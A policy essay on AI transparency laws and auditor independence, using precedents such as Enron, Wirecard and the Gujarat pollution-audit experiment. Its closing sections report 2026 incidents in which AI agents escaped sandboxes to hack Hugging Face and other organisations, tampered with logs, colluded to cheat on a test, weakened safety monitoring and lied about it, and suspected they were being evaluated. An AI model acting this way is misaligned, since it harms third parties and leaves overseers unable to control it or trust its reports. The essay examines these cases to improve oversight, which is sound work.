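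Doctors might still change their behavior because they know someone could look. Earlier state laws give some evidence. Maine and West Virginia collected reports of payments without publishing the doctors' names, and Pham-Kanter, Alexander and Nair (2012) found little or no switching from branded to generic drugs and no savings on prescriptions. After Massachusetts published names, Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2020) found that doctors there prescribed fewer branded drugs in all three classes they studied, and thought doctors were policing themselves. But the Massachusetts law also restricted gifts, so publication may not explain the whole decline.

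The database has been more useful to people who check researchers' statements. In 2018 The New York Times and ProPublica reported that José Baselga, the chief medical officer of Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, had failed to disclose industry ties in dozens of research articles. The database showed that companies had paid him nearly $3.5 million in about four years. He resigned within days. Cole Wayant and colleagues (2018) used the database to check 344 cancer doctors who had published drug trials, and found that 32% had not fully disclosed their payments. In both cases the companies had reported the payments, so anyone could find omissions by comparing the database with the researchers' own disclosures.

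Since 1995, scientists with federal health grants have had to tell their university about relevant outside income, and the university decides whether it creates a conflict of interest. In 2008 a Senate inquiry found that a prominent psychiatrist at Emory University had earned more than $2.8 million from drug companies over about seven years and had not told the university about at least $1.2 million of it. In 2011 the government halved the reporting threshold to $5,000 and made universities tell the public about conflicts, either on a website or on request. There is little evidence on whether scientists gave up any outside income as a result.

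### When admitting a conflict makes advice worse

Disclosing a conflict of interest could even do harm. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Volunteers guessed how much money was in jars of coins they saw only briefly from a distance, and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers who could study the jars up close gave each volunteer a suggestion. Some advisers earned more when the volunteer guessed accurately. Others earned more when the volunteer guessed high, and half of the volunteers they advised were told this.

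| How the adviser was paid | Adviser's average suggestion | Volunteer's average guess |
|---|---|---|
| For accurate guesses | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| For high guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| For high guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure led advisers to exaggerate by another $4. Volunteers discounted the advice more, but not enough, so their guesses rose by $1.33 and they earned less than they would have without disclosure. The advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, or felt freer to mislead someone who had been warned.

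Guessing coins is very different from running a company, and the advisers in that experiment could not get rid of their conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict, and those who would have to disclose it tended to avoid it. So disclosure seems to help more when people can change what they have to disclose. An AI developer can run a better test or give its safety team more compute, and having to publish the details may push it to do so. A general admission that it is under commercial pressure is more like the coin experiment, because the company can't stop needing revenue and readers won't know how much to discount its claims.

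### Which conditions AI disclosure meets

| Rule | Standard format | Reader able to act | Enforcement | Evidence of changed conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securities reporting, extended in 1964 | Yes | Shareholders | Regular | Moderate: managers seem to have served shareholders better |
| Mine safety records in financial reports | Yes, based on government records | Investors and executives | Inspectors already fined mines | Strong: fewer violations and injuries |
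| Cyberattack reports | Partly | Investors | None under the new item by May 2026 | Faster notices; effect on security unknown |
| Trial registration | Yes | Journals | Journals refuse unregistered trials | Strong for registering; suggestive for honest reporting |
| Trial results | Yes | Few readers with any power | No fines by the end of 2024 | Weak: 41% on time |
| Payments to doctors | Yes | Mostly journalists and researchers | Rare | Some, where names were public |

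A standard format makes the other conditions easier to meet, although the trial results law had one and it was not enough. Kaplan and Irvin could count successes and failures because each registered trial had named a main outcome and the registry keeps dated copies of every change. Frameworks and system cards have no common format, so an outsider attempting a similar count would spend most of the time deciding what was comparable. New York's new office could use its rulemaking power to set a common format, and a public archive of every version of every framework would cost very little.

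Some readers of AI disclosures could act on them, although no law requires them to. Large customers, such as federal agencies, banks and hospitals, could together play a role close to that of the medical journals by refusing to buy a model without a complete report in an agreed format. Developers need those customers about as much as researchers need journals. Ordinary users are more like the patients who never opened the payments database, so a law that relied on them to respond to disclosures would probably change little.

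Officials have the legal power to enforce disclosure and a much easier job than the FDA, which had thousands of trials to follow. California's attorney general could check in an afternoon whether the five main developers had published what the law requires, though checking whether they had told the truth would take far longer.

The facts disclosed about mines and doctors came from someone other than the subject, an advantage that the usual list of conditions for effective disclosure leaves out. Government inspectors recorded the mines' violations, and drug companies reported what they paid doctors. AI developers, by contrast, write their own transparency reports. Cloud providers could supply a second source on compute, but the only comparable source on safety would be an outside evaluator or auditor with access to the company's records.

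## Whether auditors paid by the companies they audit can be independent

An outside auditor is useful only if it will report bad news about its client. Under the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act, the developer chooses the auditor, pays it and can replace it, an arrangement known as "auditee pays".

Suppose an auditor charges $1 million a year and hopes to keep a client for another five years. If a critical report makes dismissal 30 percentage points more likely, writing it costs the auditor $1.5 million in expected fees. Both measures forbid developers from tying the fee to the result, but this doesn't remove the pressure, because the auditor could still lose future contracts. Other developers may also notice the report and choose a more lenient auditor.

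An auditor's concern for its reputation works against the incentive to please the client, since nobody will pay much for the approval of a firm that approves everything. Financial auditors have had more than a century to build reputations worth protecting, so their record is a fair test of how well reputation keeps auditors independent.

### Enron and the rules that followed

Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, hid debts in partnerships that its finance chief ran. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, approved the accounts. Brundage and colleagues note that Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, including for work that Andersen then had to audit. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to drop Enron, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and kept it as a client. When Carl Bass, one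 of the firm's accounting specialists, objected to Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Andersen collapsed the next year, after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice by shredding Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

The $52 million Enron paid Andersen was less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole had more reason to protect its reputation than to keep Enron as a client. But the Houston partners who made the decisions depended on Enron far more than the firm did. Some professions treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. Enron's share of Andersen's revenue was far below those thresholds.

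Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, whose costs to companies were much higher than officials had forecast. It changed the auditor's position in several ways:

- An audit firm can no longer sell an audit client certain services, such as bookkeeping or designing its financial systems.
- The partner in charge of an audit must hand it over after five years.
- A committee of independent directors hires, pays and oversees the auditor, so managers no longer do.
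- A firm can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that audit within the previous year.
- A new overseer, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspects audits and can fine or ban auditors. A levy on listed companies and brokers pays for it.

The company still pays its auditor and can keep the same firm for decades. Three former chairmen of the SEC asked Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but it declined. The PCAOB revived the idea in 2011 and dropped it after the House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 to forbid such a rule.

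The evidence that consulting work compromises audits is weaker than the Enron case suggests. Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam (2002) found that auditors who earned more from non-audit services were no less willing to warn that a client might fail. Limiting consulting was still sensible, but it did not remove the larger source of pressure, which is the audit contract itself.

### What inspectors find

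Every year the PCAOB inspects some of each large firm's audits to check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. Among the Big Four firms, which audit about 80% of the US stock market by value, 26% of the inspected audits failed in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) reports failure rates of 34% and 33% for the next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton. Across all the firms the PCAOB inspected in 2024, the rate was 39%. Auditors of brokerages did worst. *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (Bloomberg Tax, 2026) reports faults in 66% of their audits inspected in 2025.

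A company's accounts can be right even when inspectors fault the audit, as the PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on Deloitte, where it faulted three of 64 audits. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the auditing industry, adds in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* that inspectors concentrate on risky audits, so the results may not be typical. Even so, the firms signed many opinions without enough evidence, knowing that inspectors might check.

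The fall to 8% is hard to believe. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that a drop this large would happen by chance about once in 14,000 times, and that the earlier trend pointed to a rate of 14% to 17%. Ernst & Young's (EY's) rate fell from 37% to 5% in two years. The PCAOB published a study explaining the previous year's smaller improvement but none explaining the fall to 8%.

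Changes at the board offer another explanation. In 2025 the House voted to abolish the PCAOB, but the Senate removed the clause. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members, cut its budget sharply and made it reduce staff. In July 2026 a law firm told auditors that "there has never been a better time" to challenge inspection findings. Auditors see drafts of the inspection reports on them and can secretly ask the board to make changes. A post on CLS Blue Sky Blog suggests, while acknowledging that this is speculation, that the board removed some findings. It bases this partly on the reports' dates, which were the same for all four reports in 2025 but spread over nine weeks in 2026. The firms may also have improved, but secrecy rules prevent outsiders from finding out how much.

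Brundage and colleagues want a similar board to oversee AI auditors. A law creating that board could require it to publish how many of its inspectors' findings it had dropped and why. This would show whether the board had become lenient, without exposing any developer's secrets.

### Wirecard and what an audit promises

Wirecard, a German payments company, admitted in June 2020 that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved its accounts for about a decade. According to the Financial Times, for several years EY did not ask a Singapore bank directly about money that Wirecard claimed to hold there, and relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee. Germany's audit regulator later fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on new listed clients for two years.

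The fees may have played a part, but EY's simplest failure was accepting evidence that came through the client. An auditor of an AI company would make the same mistake if it accepted the developer's spreadsheet of training runs without asking the cloud provider for its own records.

Many investors had assumed that auditors would catch a fraud of this size. Auditors promise only "reasonable assurance" that accounts contain no material misstatement, which is less than the public expects, and this difference is called the expectations gap. Audits have a poor record of detecting deliberate deception. In 1,921 cases of fraud by employees and managers that the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners collected for its 2024 report, outside auditors first detected 3%, while tips exposed 43%. Many of those cases were thefts too small to be noticed in an audit of the accounts, but the figures still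 suggest that auditors of AI companies should talk to employees privately.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 a court order has required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. An audit firm could lose its license for false reports. It could not serve a plant for more than three years in a row, so Gujarat already had the rotation of firms that Congress had refused to impose on accountants.

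It didn't work. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so auditors were probably inventing some of the readings. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. For two years, it applied to about half of 473 plants, which the researchers picked at random:

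1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges rechecked 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

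The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also rechecked readings at some of these plants without warning their auditors.

Under the old arrangement, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, often placing them just below it. *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013) reports that 59% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while ordinary audits reported that only 7% did. The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and the new one led them to report more honestly.

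Average pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the research network that ran the experiment. A few very dirty plants account for much of this, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings nearly halves the effect. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because most of the cuts came from the worst polluters, who had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close the plant or ordered its power cut off in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Under the Illinois law, a bad report has no automatic consequence, so an honest audit might do less to change a developer's conduct.

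Because the four changes came as a package, the experiment can't show how much each contributed, though auditors started reporting higher pollution as soon as their pay depended on accuracy. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. A randomly assigned auditor could still take a bribe if nobody rechecked the readings, and with rechecks alone, companies would still seek out lenient auditors.

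Gujarat adopted only part of the package. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that the state introduced random assignment and fixed fees in 2015 but still had no independent on-site rechecks four years later. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how well Gujarat's current system works. Two other states considered similar schemes but changed nothing.

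The Gujarat experiment is also an imperfect guide to AI. An engineer can check a chimney reading by measuring again ten days later with the same equipment. A second AI auditor could similarly rerun a hacking test or compare logs, but two honest teams might disagree about whether a company's safeguards are good enough. Paying for accuracy would be risky where nobody knows the right answer, since auditors might copy each other. Gujarat's auditors also spent about three days a year at each plant, while an AI auditor may need months to understand a company. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases.

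The size of the effect probably won't carry over to AI audits either. Gujarat's auditors invented numbers for a few hundred dollars, and established AI evaluators are unlikely to be that crude. They are more likely to soften a conclusion or put off an awkward question until next year, which would be hard to catch by rechecking their work.

### Laboratories that manufacturers pay

Makers of drugs and chemicals also pay the laboratories that test their products on animals. In the 1970s Industrial Bio-Test, near Chicago, did more than a third of this testing in the United States. In 1976 Adrian Gross, an FDA pathologist, noticed results that looked too good. Investigators found that staff had invented data and replaced dead animals with new ones without recording it. Regulators reviewed hundreds of the laboratory's studies and found most invalid. In 1983 a jury convicted three former managers,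 one of whom had come to the laboratory from Monsanto, a client, and later returned there.

The FDA responded with a set of rules called Good Laboratory Practice, which it completed in 1978. Each study needs a written plan and a named scientist in charge. A quality unit, separate from the people doing the study, inspects the work as it happens. The laboratory must keep the raw data and let inspectors in, and the FDA won't consider the study if the laboratory refuses inspection. Manufacturers still choose and pay their laboratories, but anyone who fakes a result now also has to fake many dated records.

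AI developers could keep such records cheaply, because most of their testing already happens on computers that log it. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) argues that without records made at the time, oversight under the FRONTIER Act would begin too late. Rules on what to log and how long to keep the logs would help even an auditor the developer chose.

Even good records need inspectors to check them. The FDA inspects human trials by visiting hospitals and clinics and comparing patients' files with the data the company submitted. The health department's inspector general estimated in 2007 that the FDA had inspected only about 1% of trial sites over six years. The FDA's findings also tended to go unreported. Charles Seife (2015) identified 57 published trials in which the FDA had found serious problems at one or more sites, including falsified data. Of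 the 78 resulting journal articles, three mentioned the problems. There are few enough frontier AI developers that inspectors could visit all of them, so publishing the findings may be harder than carrying out the inspections.

### Boeing's own certifiers

The US aviation regulator has long let some of a manufacturer's engineers certify parts on its behalf. The regulator used to appoint these engineers, but from 2009 Boeing chose and managed its own. On the 737 MAX, they were supposed to represent the regulator, but Boeing paid their salaries and decided their promotions. When they raised concerns, managers often overruled them to keep to the schedule.

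During test flights, Boeing greatly strengthened a system that could push the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor failed, and key officials at the regulator did not know about the change. A 2020 law limited self-certification and gave the regulator a say over whom the company appoints to do it. Outside auditors would be more independent than Boeing's engineers. But if a developer can replace its auditors and officials lack the expertise to question their reports, the auditors could be in much the same position as those engineers.

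### What the FRONTIER Act would and wouldn't prevent

The U.S. House of Representatives bill bars a developer and its compliance auditor from holding a financial interest in each other. This probably means ownership, since a ban on all financial ties would rule out the audit fee itself, so it may not cover a consulting contract. The bill's audit clause does not limit consulting, require auditor rotation or impose a waiting period before an auditor can take a job with the client. It is weaker on these points than the rules for accountants.

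The licensed IVOs that would judge the largest developers' safeguards would face tougher rules. They would have to disclose their funding and review their own staff for conflicts of interest, and the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could add restrictions like those in Sarbanes-Oxley. The Government Accountability Office would report to Congress every year on whether IVOs were independent of the industry. But developers would still choose their IVOs, and the bill doesn't stop them from switching.

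The bill partly provides for a Gujarat-style recheck, because the Under Secretary can order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings. As written, officials would have to choose each time whether to use this power, and using it could look like an accusation. It would work better if they announced that a second IVO would recheck one report in five, chosen at random. If five companies each received two reports a year, only two would need rechecking.

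### Other ways to choose and pay an auditor

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to having companies pay their own auditors, but don't recommend one, because there is little evidence about them. They call for progress on the question by the end of 2026.

| Arrangement | Can the developer choose a lenient auditor? | Who pays | Main remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois law and FRONTIER Act | Yes | The developer | The auditor fears losing the client |
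| Pooled fees, with the developer still choosing | Yes | All developers, through a levy | Lenient auditors still win more work |
| Assignment by government | No | The developer at a fixed price, or a levy | Officials could favor or punish a company |
| Insurer hires the auditor | Only by changing insurer | The insurer, out of premiums | The insurer can ignore losses above the policy's limit |
| Large customers hire the auditor | No | Banks, hospitals and other buyers | Each buyer waits for another to pay, and the developer can refuse access |

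A shared pool to pay auditors would be easy to fund. If five developers each spent $3.3 billion a year on AI, a 0.1% levy on that spending would raise about $17 million, enough for three AAL-2 audits of each developer at $1 million per audit. But a pool would do little to make auditors independent if developers still chose them.

Insurers pay for accidents, so they have a good reason to want accurate audits, but only for losses up to the policy's limit. An insurer that covers $500 million of damage loses the same amount whether an accident costs $1 billion or $1 trillion, so it has no reason to pay for an audit that distinguishes between them. Insurers are better placed to demand audits for ordinary harms, such as faulty medical advice, than for catastrophes.

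Credit ratings give some evidence on whether customers should pay for audits. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Günter Strobl and Han Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the rated companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake. This supports having the people who rely on an audit pay for it, but AI customers would also need a legal right to send an auditor into the developer.

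Assigning auditors to companies looks like the most promising change. In Gujarat's statewide scheme, plants still pay for their audits, but the price is fixed and software picks the auditor at random. An auditor can take a company's money and stay fairly independent if the company can't choose it, bargain with it or dismiss it. A random draw from a licensed list would also leave officials little room to send a hostile auditor to a company the administration disliked, which matters more after what has happened to the PCAOB. For AI companies, an assignment of several years that the company couldn't end or renew would give the auditor time to learn the business.

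### A few companies and a few hundred experts

Each of these schemes is harder to run because the field is small. An auditor whose only clients were the five main American developers, all paying the same fee, would get 20% of its income from each, above the 10% or 15% that worries regulators elsewhere. It would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to bring each one's share below 15%. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could take other kinds of work.

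An auditor that takes no money from the company can still depend on it. A nonprofit funded by donations needs the company's permission to test the next model, and the company could refuse after a harsh report. An assigned auditor would therefore need a legal right of access as well as a guaranteed fee.

*AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) argues that enough talent exists outside the developers, and names METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, security companies and the big audit firms. Freedman runs Fathom, a group that promotes licensed verifiers. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialized evaluators have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI. The big audit firms have far more people, but some of them also do business with developers. PwC became the first reseller of OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise in 2024, and Deloitte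 agreed in 2025 to give Anthropic's Claude to more than 470,000 of its staff. Rules like those for financial auditors would probably make these firms choose between selling a developer's products and auditing that developer.

Many of the best candidates for audit teams used to work for a developer and still own shares in it. Brundage and colleagues would bar a lead auditor from owning shares in the audited company, but let other team members keep theirs if they disclose them. Disclosure seems too weak for a specialist whose opinion could move the share price. A stricter rule would have to give people time to sell, because Brundage and colleagues note that former employees of a private company can struggle to sell quickly.

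A long waiting period before former employees of developers can work on audits would exclude many of those who know where to look for problems. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting them work on narrow technical questions under someone else's lead. The rule should be stricter for auditors who go to work for developers. Someone who has just left a company may be loyal to it or angry with it, but an auditor who hopes to be hired by the company has a reason to please it throughout the audit. Barring auditors from joining a developer for a year or two after auditing it would reduce that temptation, though audit organizations would have to pay people enough to accept the restriction.

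## What disclosure and outside review of AI companies have produced so far

The record of disclosure and outside review is short, because California's SB 53 took effect only in January 2026 and outsiders got their closest look inside frontier developers the same year. But a series of incidents in 2026, in which AI agents broke into other organizations' systems, shows how long the public waits to hear of a serious failure when the law leaves disclosure mostly to the company.

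### How much developers publish

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions, in the latest edition of a survey that began in 2023. Of the questions, 34 cover what went into a model (such as data, labor and compute), 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects. A company earns a point for each adequate disclosure, so a developer could score well by candidly describing poor safeguards. Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index, and the researchers gathered the information on the other six, including Anthropic and xAI.

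The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36. Wan and colleagues suggest that the biggest developers want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a high one.

Part of the fall may come from changes to the survey. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, notes that the 2025 edition was the first to change the questions. Companies that write their own reports also tend to score higher, which may explain some of the 37 points that the French developer Mistral lost after it stopped writing its own. It can't explain Meta's fall from 60 to 31, because Meta did write its own report. Some companies also withheld facts they had published before. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

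Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute, how customers use their models, and the effects of that use. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Such overlap makes a model look more capable than it is, because the model has already seen the answers. SB 53 may raise companies' next scores for safety plans and danger thresholds, but it doesn't require figures on data or compute. Outsiders still lack the compute figures that determine which companies the law covers.

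### The first year of SB 53

The first public dispute over compliance came in February 2026. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with high cyber risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that it needed the extra safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this model couldn't do. OpenAI also conceded that its wording was "ambiguous".

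In May, OpenAI published a more specific document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which commits it to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project found none of these tiers in the system cards for three releases between June and September, the last of them GPT-6 Astra. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had instead rated the models under a different internal framework, which doesn't assess loss of control. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies with the law and describes the *Frontier Governance Framework* as an explanation of how its practices align with regulation.

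The February dispute was about what a sentence meant, but anyone could check the September complaint by searching three documents. OpenAI's lawyers may conclude that the next version should promise less.

A nonprofit made both complaints, and no fine under SB 53 has become public. Enforcement has so far relied on complaints instead of routine checks, as ARI predicted in November 2025. Attorney General Rob Bonta said in September that his office was looking "very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng 2026, *Rob Bonta*). Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan said at an August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

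The public can't tell how many incident reports or whistleblower complaints California has received. State officials must publish anonymized yearly summaries starting in 2027, according to ObjectSecurity.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues reviewed the law for the Carnegie Endowment in November 2026 and call it a critical first step. They want California to ensure officials receive enough information about serious incidents, and to build up the supply of outside evaluation. They consider basic choices still open, such as how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports. One of the writers has since joined the state office that receives those reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser to the project now works at OpenAI. Because the field has so few experts, regulators and companies often recruit the same people.

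### The Hugging Face hack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. It ran them as agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The agents used a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. The Decoder reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behavior to realize what had happened, and that Hugging Face had by then contacted the FBI.

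An official from California's Office of Emergency Services told the August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why the California, New York and Illinois laws arguably did not require one. The hack injured nobody and did limited damage, so it could be reportable only under the category for models that deceive their developers, which also requires a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

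When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, outsiders didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August investigators reported that the agents had tried to tamper with logs, which makes the case for deception stronger. OpenAI could still argue that stealing an answer sheet is weak evidence of a risk of mass death. Arnold and Llerena object that officials need a report to judge how dangerous an incident was, but these laws require the company to judge that itself to determine whether it has to report.

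A shorter deadline would probably have made little difference to the timing, because the deadlines run from when the company discovers an incident and OpenAI seems to have gone public well within California's 15 days. A better law would have produced more detail, since the existing ones require little more than a date and a short description. OpenAI had opposed California's law, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, but it now wants the rules to go beyond reporting (Fortune, 2026).

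### Incidents that took months to emerge

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic found that a contractor's mistake had left a test environment connected to the internet months before, and that its models had used the connection to hack three other companies. The models took data in one attack and left malware in another. Freedman and Hadfield point out that nobody detected this at the time. Soon afterwards, Meta disclosed a hack by one of its models.

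A reporting deadline could not have helped while Anthropic didn't know what had happened. Finding out sooner would have required a duty to search the logs, or an auditor who searched them. The sequence of events is also good evidence for publishing incidents, because a confidential report from OpenAI to California would not have prompted Anthropic to look.

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Even if California's law had covered the breach, OpenAI would have reported it to California, not Australia. A duty to tell the victim promptly would have been more useful, but none of the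 three state laws imposes one.

Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) that OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving by 16 October. Most dated from May or June. On 20 October, OpenAI described two more recent cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. ABC News (2026) reported that OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. These cases seem closer to California's deception category than the Hugging Face hack does. But a company that considers the behavior benign can conclude that it doesn't increase the risk of catastrophe and so doesn't have to be reported.

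Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes actions that Claude took on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one July case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

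| Incident in 2026 | How outsiders learned of it | Delay | What would have shortened the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models break into three companies | Anthropic chose to disclose it after searching its records | Months | A duty to search logs, or an audit |
| OpenAI's agents hijack a German website, May | Reuters revealed it | Months | A duty to report any unauthorized access |
| OpenAI's agent breaches the Medicare portal, June | The Australian government heard in September | About three months | A duty to tell the victim, if OpenAI already knew |
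| OpenAI's agents hack Hugging Face, July | The victim announced the breach, then OpenAI chose to explain it | Days | Little; a broader duty would have added detail |
| Claude sends police a false tip, July | Anthropic chose to disclose it | About two months | Faster detection, then a duty to tell the victim |

None of these incidents is known to have become public because an AI law required it. Arnold and Llerena note that under a voluntary system, companies that disclose information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. Frank companies may therefore look the most dangerous. CalMatters (2025) reported that only three of the 13 companies in the transparency index regularly published incident reports, so the number of incidents a developer discloses is a poor guide to how good its controls are.

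### What outside reviewers found

In an early cross-check between rivals, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models in mid-2025, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 model behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's models answered more of them and made more mistakes. Competitors have the expertise to find faults in each other's models and a commercial reason to look for them, but neither company saw the other's unreleased models or internal records.

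In October 2025 the evaluator METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of whether its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the company's work or contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic had rated the risk as very low but not negligible, and METR agreed. METR had more access than in any of its earlier evaluations and read the unredacted report, so it could tell readers something about the redacted passages. However, Anthropic had written the case and gathered the evidence that METR reviewed.

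METR's next project, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), was closer to an audit. METR examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), it used the companies' most capable internal models and non-public information, such as how the companies used those models. The companies had no right to approve the final report, according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without people knowing.

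By July, OpenAI's agents were secretly working together in a test environment. METR had described a similar, though not identical, event, which suggests that auditors with inside access can identify a real danger early. The warning did not prevent the hack. OpenAI admits in its technical report, quoted by Axios in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response.

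Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI control, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary with the same title that the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes then used an unauthorized message board, and some spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheats. According to Mission Local, about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

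The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, but OpenAI set the limits of their work. They examined only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how extensive its security failures were, or how well it had investigated and fixed them. Their report therefore covers the agents' conduct in detail but contains little about OpenAI's.

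METR's reports state briefly whether the company removed anything important to the conclusions. For the Hugging Face investigation, METR says OpenAI removed nothing important except where the report notes it. Other auditors should include the same statement because readers can't judge for themselves whether a redaction matters. But the statement doesn't cover questions the investigators agreed not to ask. An auditor with a legal right of access would not have had to accept those terms.

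It is hard to trace changes in a company's conduct to these reviews. OpenAI paused some work on its models and delayed Astra after the hack, and Anthropic cut off internet access for its evaluations after finding its own failures. Outside testers have found flaws that developers fixed before release, but the incidents seem to have changed companies' conduct more than any report on a whole company has. METR also relies on the developers' goodwill. According to METR's website, developers provide model access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

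### Models that suspect a test

Auditing a model relies on the model behaving the same way when nobody is testing it. The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases the model considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation.

In Anthropic's own tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used outside files or credentials in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security (2026). But it also expressed suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes its real-world behavior harder to predict.

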